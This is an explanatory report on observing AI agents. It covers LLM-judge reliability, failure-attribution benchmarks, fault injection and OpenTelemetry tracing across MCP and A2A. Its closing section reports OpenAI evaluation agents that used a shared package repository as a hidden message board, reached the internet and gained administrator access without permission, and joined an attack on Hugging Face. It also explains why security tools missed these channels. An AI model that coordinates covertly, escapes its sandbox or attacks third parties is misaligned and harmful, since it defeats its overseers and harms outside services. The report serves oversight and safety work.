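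The 78% measures the judge's repeatability (how often it gives the same answer again), not its validity (whether the answer is right). A judge that labeled every read of a review file "responding to assessment" would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be wrong whenever an agent opened the file for another reason, such as to check that it existed.

Unanimous votes can also arise by chance if one label is much more common than the others. A judge that ignored the exchange and randomly picked the same label 95% of the time would pick it five times in a row in 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%, of cases, which is close to Claude's 78%. Claude probably did much better than such a judge, because it had the transcript and the labels covered several purposes, but the 78% figure alone is not enough to establish that.

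*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same gap between consistency and correctness in a study of 21 model judges and about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, yet their choices depended heavily on which answer came first. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, but Qwen's rate was off by 19 percentage points.

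Claude Opus 4.6, a model closely related to Transect's judge, was only 0.4 points away. The study therefore gives no reason to suspect this bias in Transect's labels, and the labeling did not involve choosing between two answers anyway. But the study does show that a judge can make the same mistake consistently.

Norman and colleagues also found that raw agreement with human labels makes judges look better than they are. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

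κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. On one popular benchmark, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Transect can calculate similar corrections for repeated passes, but the corrected figure would still measure only the judge's agreement with itself.

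The tool has some safeguards against overconfidence. It issues a warning when average agreement between passes falls below 80% or rises above 95%. Users can replace category names with neutral codes to see whether the judge relies more on the names than on the definitions. They can also have several different models judge the same material, although the models may share errors.

To establish validity, someone has to compare the labels with a trusted reference, usually human experts' judgments. ExploitGym includes such a comparison for 58 runs. *Inspect Scout*, the Meridian Labs software library that Transect relies on, supports these checks. Pilditch and colleagues had no independent human labels for this run, and they say the validity of the purposes needs further evidence. Experts could probably label all 214 exchanges, but they would face the same gaps in the logs. If the logs don't show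 why an agent opened a file, an expert may have to guess too.

The researchers call the file-tracing part of Transect a prototype. They call their analysis descriptive because it covers a single run. To draw conclusions about the agent's research ability or the effects of the harness, they would need repeated attempts at several tasks, expert labels, and a statistical model. They did not measure whether Transect saves reviewers time or helps them find more problems. Anyone can download the software, but outsiders may not be able to repeat the analysis. As of August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues were withholding the detailed TabPFN logs because the human-written paper was still unpublished.

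## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

The gaps in the TabPFN logs hid much of what passed between the agents, but even with a complete log, someone has to work out which step made a run fail. Researchers call this failure attribution, and developers want it because they need to know which agent's instructions to change. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with multi-agent systems at a multinational company. Attribution to individual agents was among the features they asked for most. One interviewee sometimes waited ten minutes for a workflow to finish just to check a fix.

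### A wrong quote in six steps

Suppose the sales manager from the first section asks for another quote on 50 office chairs. This time no file is out of date, and the log contains every message and tool result. The supplier charges $95 a chair, or $80 each for orders of 100 or more, so the correct total is $4,750.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the pricing agent for the supplier's price |
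| 2 | Pricing agent | Opens the price list, which shows both prices |
| 3 | Pricing agent | Reports a price of $80 |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Passes on the $80 and asks the drafting agent for a quote on 50 chairs |
| 5 | Drafting agent | Writes a quote for $4,000 |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Sends the quote to the manager |

The wrong total first appears at step 5, but the drafting agent multiplied correctly. The pricing agent had picked the wrong price at step 3. If it had reported $95, the other agents would probably have produced the right quote without doing anything differently.

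The usual definition of the task captures this. Let *Z*(*r*) be 1 if run *r* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *r*<sub>*t*</sub> be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step *t* had acted correctly. The steps that could have saved a failed run are then

*C*(*r*) = {*t* : *Z*(*r*) = 1 and *Z*(*r*<sub>*t*</sub>) = 0}.

The decisive step is the smallest *t* in *C*(*r*), and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. In the chair example, *C*(*r*) might be {3, 4, 5, 6}, because the other agents could have checked the price list before going on. The decisive step is then 3, and the pricing agent is responsible. "Responsible" is only a debugging label here and does not imply legal responsibility.

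*r*<sub>*t*</sub> never happened, so a person labelling the log has to imagine it. A program can replay the run with one step changed, but a single replay is weak evidence because agents behave differently each time. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the overall structure of their interactions was stable, but the order of calls, performance and reliability varied. If the chair system would have recovered from the wrong price in three out of ten attempts anyway, one success after correcting step 3 could be luck. A careful test would replay the run many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

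### Three benchmarks from 2025

Most later work builds on three datasets from 2025, which ask different questions about a failed run.

The MAST taxonomy classifies failures by what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by analysing 150 logs with expert annotators, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. They also built a language-model annotator to apply the taxonomy at scale, and released 1,642 annotated logs from seven popular frameworks.

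The taxonomy is limited because the agents in the systems studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the 14 kinds of failure, including loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

The Who&When dataset tests whether a method can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs labeled by human experts, of which 126 came from agent teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from hand-crafted teams. The methods originally tested on it found the right step in at most 25.5% of the runs from algorithm-assembled teams and 8.8% of those from hand-crafted teams.

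The task in *TRAIL* (2025) is to find every error in a log and identify its location and kind. People marked 841 errors in 148 logs, of which 117 came from general-assistant tasks and 31 from software repair. *TRAIL* describes MAST as covering only reasoning and coordination, and presents its own coverage as broader.

TRAIL's strictest score, joint accuracy, requires both the location and the kind of error to be right, but later papers describe it in two ways. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes it as the share of marked errors that a method finds, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the share of a method's reported errors that are right. If a log has five marked errors and a method reports ten, four of them correctly, the first description gives 80% and the second gives 40%. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable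 only if they were calculated with the same formula.

### How far accuracy has moved

By 2026, the best published step accuracy on Who&When had risen to 52% on the algorithm-generated logs and 28% on the hand-crafted ones, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026). Accuracy had doubled on the first subset and tripled on the second, but the second has only 58 logs, so the number located correctly rose from about 5 to about 16.

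In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported a further improvement on both subsets. It also found that every method identified the right agent much more often than the right step. The previous leading method had identified the agent in 77–78% of logs in each subset, but the step in only 29% of the hand-crafted logs and 52% of the others. Knowing the agent still narrows the search. In the chair example, a developer who knew that the pricing agent was responsible would have two steps to check instead of six.

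Some of the progress came from specialised training. *AgenTracer* describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on failures that software had labelled. On Who&When, the model outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

Failures are still hard to locate in longer logs. *TRAJDEBUG* (August 2026) tested methods on several kinds of agent task. Its own method found the critical step in 34% of logs on average, compared with 26% when the same model received only the log and a question. In one comparison, it reached 53% on tau2-bench but only 24% on SWE-Bench Pro, where a log averages 120 steps. That is much better than a random guess, which would be right less than 1% of the time, but a developer who trusted the answer would still start in the wrong place about three times out of four.

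### Rules that never read the log

Accuracy figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline, so Naagarajan and Streif compared attribution methods with rules that always pick the first, middle or last step. On Who&When, always picking the first step is right in 16% of the algorithm-generated logs, and always picking the last is right in 12% of the hand-crafted ones. The benchmark's original best result on the hand-crafted logs was below 12%. The best 2026 systems have improved on this, reaching up to 3.2 times the accuracy of the simple rule.

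Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failed customer-service runs from tau-bench. In three of its five groups, the crude rule of always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method they tested. Most of these agents had given up, for example by handing the customer to a human, when they could still have completed the task. No single action had ruined the run, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the failure, and that point is usually near the end.

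They then looked for failures with a more definite cause. Their software replayed 596 failed runs by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and searched for the first change to the database after which the correct outcome was impossible. It found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). Among failures with such a step, always picking the last step did little better than chance. The share of failures with such a step varied widely by task and model, from 2% for Llama on the shop tasks to 36% for Llama on the airline tasks and 87% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks in tau2-bench.

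The point of no return can come later than the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. In the chair example, the agents could have fixed the price at any time before the quote went out, so a search for the point of no return would select step 6. The usual definition, which looks for the earliest step, gives step 3. Both answers are defensible, but a benchmark that allows a single label can mark only one as correct.

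Success in finding the decisive step can depend more on how that step is defined than on the ability to read a log. When Naagarajan and Streif asked the model Mistral Small to find the decisive step in one group of airline runs, it was right 41% of the time. After they explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, it was right 85% of the time.

### Planting a known error

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by causing the failure themselves, a method called fault injection. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators introduced an error at a chosen step of a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Because the original run succeeded without the error, they have much better evidence of the cause than someone who reads the log of a failed run.

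Planted errors can leave traces that natural errors do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the Who&When Pro logs of an agent that plays text games. The injection process left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A model could get a nearly perfect score on that subset by noticing where the reasoning stops, without being any better at finding errors in ordinary logs.

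Fault injection also lets researchers follow how an error spreads. *TRACE* (2026) planted faults in the material that agents consult. In one case, a file of payment instructions set the threshold for an extra check at $50,000 instead of the $25,000 in company policy. The expected result was that an agent would send a $45,000 invoice through the ordinary payment route. Later steps would then ignore warnings in the data that the invoice needed a procurement review and that approval was still pending. Someone who started from the ignored warnings would find two apparent mistakes, although the wrong threshold caused both.

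*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that introduces faults at the boundaries between agents. It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool time out, or garble a model's response. The user runs a task normally, runs it again with the fault, and compares the two traces. The second trace marks the fault, so the user knows where the trouble began.

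So far the researchers have tested only delays. They used 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task under each condition, and defined amplification as

extra running time / injected delay.

In a simple system with a planner and a coder, a one-second delay to a message between the two agents made the whole run 1.3 seconds longer on average. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents act as a software company, the same kind of delay added an average of 59.2 seconds. Delaying a model call instead added 48.1 seconds.

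These averages suggest that ChatDev is most sensitive to delays between agents, but the median is higher for a delayed model call (13.9 seconds) than for a delayed message (6.6 seconds). A few very slow runs must have raised the averages, and some of those may have been slow for other reasons, since multi-agent systems vary so much from run to run. The experiment shows that a small delay can be followed by a much larger one, but it is weak evidence about which boundary matters most. It also doesn't show how far the effects of a shortened or missing message would spread, which is closer to what went wrong with the chair quote.

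### When several steps could take the blame

The definition of a decisive step assumes that people agree on which actions would have been correct. In the chair example, the orchestrator did not mention the quantity when it asked for the price. If it had asked for the price of 50 chairs, the pricing agent would probably have reported $95. Someone who expects an orchestrator to give complete instructions would blame step 1, while someone who expects a pricing agent to report both prices would blame step 3. Both have read the same complete log and disagree only about how the agents should have divided the work.

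Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that such disagreements are normal. They hired three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs, explain why, and describe what the agent should have done. The experts worked separately and received no guidance on which strategy to treat as correct. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%.

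Careless reading probably doesn't explain the experts' disagreement. They had at least five years' experience in AI and spent about 31 minutes on each hand-crafted log, which averaged 33 steps. But the figures don't measure agreement on the decisive step, because each expert could mark as many steps as they liked. Three people could agree on the earliest serious mistake and still differ over which later steps made things worse. Clearer instructions might have reduced the disagreement.

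Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of the TRAIL logs they examined had errors marked in more than one place, so choosing one as the cause takes further judgement. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some logs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers about the cause, even though the researchers know which error they planted.

People agree much more on broader questions. Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 between annotators who classified failures by type. They had refined the categories through rounds of discussion, which would have raised the figure. Their language-model annotator had a kappa of 0.77 with the human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked whether the agent or a defect in the task caused failures on a software benchmark. Human annotators had a kappa of 0.929, and the best model, which could run code and tests while it investigated,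 reached 0.833.

So a developer can probably trust a judgement about what kind of failure occurred more than one about which step caused it. Researchers In and colleagues propose ranking steps by how many reviewers marked them as faulty, so that developers start with the ones everyone agrees on. They scored models on how closely the models' rankings matched the experts', with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted logs, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter, automatically generated logs, where random rankings scored 0.31.

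In and colleagues make a good case that a single label can mark a sensible answer as wrong. But they go too far in concluding that models had seemed so poor at attribution because of earlier benchmarks rather than a lack of ability. Their scoring gives credit for finding any of several steps, which is easier than finding one specific step, and a score of 0.44 on long logs leaves a lot of room for improvement.

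### Noticing a failing run before it ends

Failure attribution starts after a run has failed, when the money for it has already been spent. *CatchBench* (2026) treats catching a failure during the run as a separate problem from explaining it afterwards. Catching a failure may not require knowing which step caused it, since an agent that repeats the same search five times is probably failing, whatever the cause.

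Li and colleagues tested this on the 165 GAIA runs described earlier. Their software checked for repeated actions, searches that returned nothing new, and consecutive tool errors. It issued warnings in 56 of the 67 runs that ended without a usable answer. In those 56 runs, an average of 58.1% of the tokens came after the first warning, so stopping there would have saved more than half the computation.

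However, their figures imply that 27 of the 98 usable answers came from runs that had already triggered a warning. Stopping every run at its first warning would have lost those answers, although not all of them were correct. The researchers therefore suggest using warnings to redirect the agents instead. In a trial on ten tasks, a warning made the system vary its searches or open more sources, and eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer. In failed runs, the share of tokens spent after a warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% comes from a single run.

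None of these signals would have caught the chair quote. Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect silent failures like this one from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They measured how far each run departed from a reference built from successful runs. A randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% when they used only transcript length. A language model that read the transcripts was no help because it judged 99% of the runs to be failures.

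The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually lack. It also raises many false alarms when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred failed and the threshold were set to flag 10% of successful runs, only 6% of alerts would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should read first.

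## OpenTelemetry, MCP and A2A: following a task across different protocols

The benchmarks for failure attribution supply one log that covers every agent in a run. When an agent hands work to another company's agent, each company logs only its own part, and someone has to work out which entries belong to the same task. Engineers had this problem long before AI agents, because a single click on a shopping site can set off requests to many separate programs. Their solution is distributed tracing, in which each program passes the task's identifier to the programs it calls.

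Agents can now delegate through two common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to each other. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides formats and software for recording what happens during these interactions.

### How programs share a trace

Each span in a trace has a name, a start time, an end time and its own ID. It also has a trace ID, shared by every span in the task, and usually the ID of its parent, the span of the operation that triggered it. The first span, called the root, has no parent. Software can use these IDs to rebuild the whole task as a tree even if the spans come from different data centres, as OpenTelemetry's *Traces* shows with three sample spans.

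A program can use the right trace ID only if the program that called it passes the ID on. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that sets web standards, defines a header for this purpose. A header is a labelled line that accompanies a web request, and this one looks as follows:

`traceparent: 00-7c1e4a90b2d8435f96e0a1c3d5f70b28-3f9a6c21d0e4b857-01`

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace ID, the 16 after that are the ID of the sender's current span, and the last two hold settings. W3C prefers random trace IDs, and with 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, companies can each generate their own with almost no risk of a duplicate.

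The program that receives the request then does the following:

1. It looks for a valid header. If there is none, it generates a new trace ID, and its own span becomes the root of a new trace.
2. If the header is valid, it keeps the trace ID and records the sender's span as the parent of its own.
3. Before it calls another program, it replaces the sender's span ID in the header with its own.

No program needs a record of the whole route. But if one program in the middle drops the header, the trace splits in two. The next program can't detect the split because a request without a header looks like the start of a new task.

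One of the settings is a "sampled" flag, which indicates that the sender may have recorded its part of the task. Companies often keep only a sample of traces because recording every request is expensive. If two companies each independently record a random 1% of tasks, both will have records of only one task in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If the second company instead follows the first one's flag, it will record its part of every task the first company recorded. W3C recommends following the flag but lets the receiver ignore it, since the sender may have a bug, may be abusing the flag, or may be sending more traffic than the receiver can record.

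Before this standard, each maker of tracing software passed on identifiers in its own way. According to W3C, this mattered little when most applications ran on one platform and used one maker's tools, but became a problem as applications spread across several cloud services. A companion header, `tracestate`, lets each maker add its own identifiers without affecting the others'.

### What MCP and A2A transmit

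In MCP, the agent's harness runs a client that connects to a server, which provides access to a tool or data source. The client can list the available tools, call one with particular arguments, or read a resource. The examples of resource addresses in OpenTelemetry's *MCP* include one for a customer table in a database. The server returns a result, but the agent doesn't necessarily learn how the server obtained it.

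MCP messages do not always travel as web requests, so the trace identifiers go inside the message, in a field called `_meta`. Several developers were already doing this before the MCP documentation included it. MCP's naming convention would normally add a prefix to the names of these identifiers. Without an agreed exception, one developer might have written `traceparent` and another `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. A server looking for the first name would have ignored the second and started a new trace.

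Even with agreed names, developers have to link the traces themselves. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, explains in *MCP Tracing* that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default. Developers can join them by passing the identifiers along, but may prefer to keep them separate if different teams manage the client and the server.

Agents use A2A to delegate work to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, which also hosts MCP, took on A2A in August 2026.

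*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes what the agents exchange. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent sends it a message containing text, data or a link. The receiving agent usually opens a task, which has an ID, a history and a state such as "working" or "completed". The task's output, such as a report, is called an artifact.

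An agent that delegates a task through A2A does not get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A2A's specification describes agents as potentially "opaque" and aims to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives data privacy and intellectual property as the reasons. For example, a supplier's pricing agent might have the lowest price it may accept in its instructions and what other customers paid in its memory. A buyer who could read either would have an advantage when negotiating. The supplier can also change its model or tools without customers having to change anything.

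Trace identifiers preserve this privacy because they are only random numbers. A2A's 2025 documentation recommends that clients and servers take part in distributed tracing and pass on the W3C headers, whereas it requires encryption in production. Ghumare reports that A2A's development kit includes OpenTelemetry as an optional extra, and that builders complain about observability. A request may pass from one agent to another and then through a gateway to several MCP servers, with separate tracing software at each layer. If a gateway unpacks a message and sends a new one without copying the W3C headers, the trace breaks even though both agents support tracing.

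### A price request between two companies

Suppose company A wants to buy 50 chairs from company B. A's purchasing agent asks B's pricing agent for a price over A2A, and the pricing agent looks it up in B's database through MCP. The purchasing agent's request carries the `traceparent` header shown earlier. The table compares the spans when B continues A's trace and when B starts its own, with each identifier shortened to its first four characters.

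| Span | Operation | Company | Trace and parent if B continues | Trace and parent if B starts anew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52d0 | Purchasing agent begins work | A | 7c1e, no parent | 7c1e, no parent |
| 3f9a | Purchasing agent sends the request over A2A | A | 7c1e, parent 52d0 | 7c1e, parent 52d0 |
| e816 | Pricing agent handles the request | B | 7c1e, parent 3f9a | d204, no parent |
| 0b47 | Pricing agent calls the database tool through MCP | B | 7c1e, parent e816 | d204, parent e816 |
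| c9f3 | MCP server queries the price database | B | 7c1e, parent 0b47 | d204, parent 0b47 |

If B continues the trace, an investigator with all five spans can follow the request from the purchasing agent to the database query. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes how a framework for building agents already joins the two sides of an A2A call under one trace ID. Without a shared trace ID, developers have to match the services' logs by hand.

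If B starts a new trace, the companies still record all five operations, but nothing connects e816 to 3f9a. Neither trace looks broken, because A's ends with an answered request and B's begins with a root span, like any other trace.

B may have good reasons to do this. W3C allows services to restart traces for privacy, because a service that receives many requests could use their trace IDs to link them and guess who sent them. But W3C considers this danger theoretical and wants restarts to be rare. B may also do it for security, since an outsider could set the sampled flag on a flood of requests to overload B's tracing system or run up its bill, or forge trace IDs that clash with real ones and make the data unusable.

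B could also start a new trace and keep the connection with an OpenTelemetry span link, which connects a span to one in a different trace. If B stored a link to 3f9a in e816, its staff could look up which request from A had started the work. A would have no matching link to B's trace.

Without a span link, an investigator could try to match the two companies' records using the A2A task ID, which both should have. Ghumare advises developers to label their spans with this ID from the start. But A2A lets an agent answer a simple request, which may well include a price lookup, with a single message and no task. The investigator would then have to rely on the message's ID, if both companies had logged it, or on timestamps.

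Even when a trace is joined, each of the two companies stores its own spans, and the common trace ID only makes it possible to match them. Aion's tracing extension for A2A sends the identifiers only from the client to the server. Servers are supposed to connect the records in a shared tracing system rather than return trace data in their A2A responses. But a supplier has little reason to give its customers access to such a system, because it would show them how the supplier's agent works.

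A might therefore see only 52d0 and 3f9a in either case, and not know whether B had continued the trace. The difference would matter if A later disputed the price and asked B to investigate. If B had continued the trace, it could search its records for 7c1e and find the database query at once.

Suppose instead that B's agent writes its prices to a shared folder each night, and A's agent reads them the next morning. Each agent's request to the storage service can carry a header, but B's agent never sends a request to A's agent, so no header passes between them. The storage service could record both requests accurately, but in two separate traces.

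An investigator would have to match the file names, as Pilditch and colleagues did for the TabPFN run, and would again need to know which version A's agent read. If both agents used MCP to reach the folder, their spans might at least contain the same resource address.

OpenTelemetry can trace a task across an overnight delay. It has one kind of span for a program that places a job in a queue and another for the program that picks it up later, and the job can carry the identifiers between them. B could similarly write its trace ID into the price file, and A's software could read it and record a span link. But the two companies would have to agree beforehand to treat the file as a message.

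### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A joined trace is hard to search if every company labels its spans differently. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and the details attached to them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls, agents' work and MCP use.

A model span describes one call to a model. It must include the type of operation and the model's provider, and the conventions recommend adding details such as the number of tokens the model read and wrote. Other spans cover running a tool and both sides of an MCP request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has one kind of span for creating an agent and another for calling it. It also distinguishes calls to a remote agent from calls to one that runs in the same program as its caller. In the price request,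 the purchasing agent's call to B would count as remote.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the model's instructions, the chat history and the model's replies as "Opt-In", so tracing software should leave them out unless the user asks for them. The document warns that these messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data.

The chat history also includes what tools returned, such as "rainy, 57°F" from a weather tool in OpenTelemetry's example. With the default settings, B's trace would probably show that the pricing agent had queried the database, how long it took and how many tokens the model used, but not whether the database returned $80 or $95. An investigator looking into a wrong quote would need that price. The TabPFN logs had a similar gap, since they recorded the paths of files but not their contents. B's gap comes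 from a default meant for ordinary use, which B can change if it is willing to store what its customers write.

The conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each version:

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; new name for the field that identifies the provider |
| 1.38 | Records for evaluation results; more detail on tools and tool calls |
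| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Spans for retrieving documents; counts of tokens read from a cache |
| 1.41 | Tool names required in tool spans; spans for workflows; separate spans for remote and in-process agents |

Some of these changes standardize how to record information that earlier versions didn't cover. For example, version 1.38 defined a format for describing a tool call, but not for the MCP request that carried it.

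Other changes make records harder to compare. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If A's software uses the old name and B's uses the new one, a search for either name will miss the other's records. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, software that already followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default and let users opt in to the latest one, so that an update does not break existing searches. Two products can therefore both comply with the plan and still produce different records. In *Day 29｜展望*, part of a series on monitoring agents, Fngi (2026) warns that after a field is renamed, a dashboard may leave out some of the data without showing an error.

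OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI also have competitors. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on agents in Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many machines), names OpenInference, which is older than those conventions, and OpenLLMetry, which extends OpenTelemetry. The group proposes converting both to OpenTelemetry's names, but conversion cannot restore details that the original software did not record.

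The group also proposes passing on the ID of the user who gave the agent its authority. Many organisations run agents under shared accounts, and with this ID, anyone reading their logs could see which user an agent had acted for. W3C bans personal information from `traceparent` and `tracestate`, so the user's ID would travel in a separate header called `baggage`. Company A would still have to decide whether to send its employees' IDs to company B.

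In May 2026, the conventions for generative AI and MCP still had the status "Development", meaning they were not yet stable, as Greptime noted. A separate repository for the generative AI conventions existed by 22 May, when it had 123 open issues. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the gateway company TrueFoundry, the project moved the conventions there in June so that they could change on their own schedule. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers to the new location.

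Versions 1.37 to 1.41 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions included the generative AI conventions. In May, Greptime found no public timetable for a stable version of them. As of 21 August, the new repository had no official release of its own, and Wang reported that its contents still had Development status. Fngi wrote on 8 October that the conventions were still not stable. A developer who starts now may have to choose between an old release and unreleased text that could soon change.

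### Whether a common standard will close the gap

Many of these problems look typical of a young technology. Agents have been exchanging tasks over A2A only since 2025, and the conventions for MCP are newer still. Web tracing software also once had incompatible formats, and W3C's header largely solved that problem for companies that wanted to connect their traces. MCP and A2A could adopt the same header instead of inventing their own.

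Software is also improving quickly. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to modify the internal code of MCP's Python package before a server's spans could join the client's trace. Version 2 of the package passes on the identifiers without this change. Docker's agent software also uses the `_meta` field to join requests into one trace, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev (2026). Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October Anthropic began a public test of a feature that exports traces in OpenTelemetry's format, so customers can view them in their existing tools.

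Adding tracing to each new agent framework still takes a lot of engineering work. Developers have to find the right places in its code, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and update the tracing whenever the framework changes. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a team of agents that does much of this work, while engineers review the plan and the finished code. OpenTelemetry (2026) has also released a stable tool that traces Linux programs without changes to their source code. If such work continues, agents within one company will probably soon have joined traces by default.

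The argument against relying on standards is that they work only between parties who cooperate, and only in channels designed to carry messages. If every product followed every standard perfectly, the field names would no longer clash and nobody would need to modify the Python package. But B could still start a new trace, leave out the content of messages and withhold its spans, because the standards allow all three. A price file in a shared folder would also still have no header to carry the trace context.

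Agents often use channels that were not designed for tracing. An agent might run a shell command that downloads a file. The harness can record the command in a span, but an ordinary download program does not add a trace header unless someone has configured it to. Without the header, the website's operator would have a record of the request but nothing linking it to the agent's task. A tracing standard would also not have provided a header for the unauthorised message board in OpenAI's tests, which the developers had not intended as a channel.

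Both arguments are partly right, but they apply to different interactions. The case for standards is strongest within one company, where the same team can control both agents, agree on settings and send all the spans to one place. Most agents today probably work under these conditions. Even there, Fngi considers the conventions fairly mature for single model calls but less settled for how several agents work together, so most of the remaining work is on interactions between agents.

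The sceptics have better evidence when a task passes between companies, because the standards themselves let a receiver restart a trace and let an agent hide its tools and memory. Wider adoption would not change that. Removing these freedoms would have drawbacks, since the supplier in the example has legitimate reasons to keep its prices for other customers private.

A contract could do more than a new header. It could require B to keep the trace ID of each request for a year and to hand over the matching spans if the two companies disagreed about a price. B would not have to show A anything in the meantime. The contract could also require B to put a version number and a trace ID in its price file, so that both companies could trace data passed through the shared folder. But the companies can write such terms only for channels they know their agents use.

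## The hidden message board in OpenAI's evaluations

In the spring and summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work alone left notes for one another in a service meant for installing software. By mid-July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages there, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two groups of OpenAI staff had noticed the notes weeks earlier, but the company discovered its part in the attack only a week after it ended.

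Most of this history comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR. METR's two investigators worked with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR studied how the agents behaved, mainly from 7 to 13 July. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed and did comes from OpenAI alone.

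### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many tasks involve installing software, so OpenAI gave the sandboxes access to its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. The repository downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies, so the agents do not have to go online themselves. Many sandboxes used the same login.

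On 8 May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. While looking for a workaround, it happened to write a file to the repository. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach either. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own, and the repository became a message board. OpenAI later traced the first file that agents had written there to 20 April.

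The shared login let the agents write these notes without hacking anything, so a security tool that looks for break-ins would have had nothing to detect. The repository recorded these interactions from the start, but it stored the notes among software packages, where nobody would look for messages.

OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant during training, but severe cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, had risen sharply. OpenAI believes the agents were generalising from other training, in which they had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it.

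### Two early warnings and an outage

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say which team noticed or whom that team told.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but ExploitGym tests hacking skills, so signs of hacking may have looked like agents doing their task.

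The first three steps of observing an interaction had now happened. The repository had recorded the notes, and the responders had linked them to a particular evaluation and read enough to recognise a message board. Nobody acted, although the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. The responders also seem not to have realised that agents had given themselves administrator access to the repository the day before.

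The agents continued until 4 July, when their heavy use made the repository unavailable. The next day, responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the repository offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, they had stopped giving new research jobs the shared login, blocked the route to administrator access and switched to a rebuilt repository. The rebuild happened to clear the message board.

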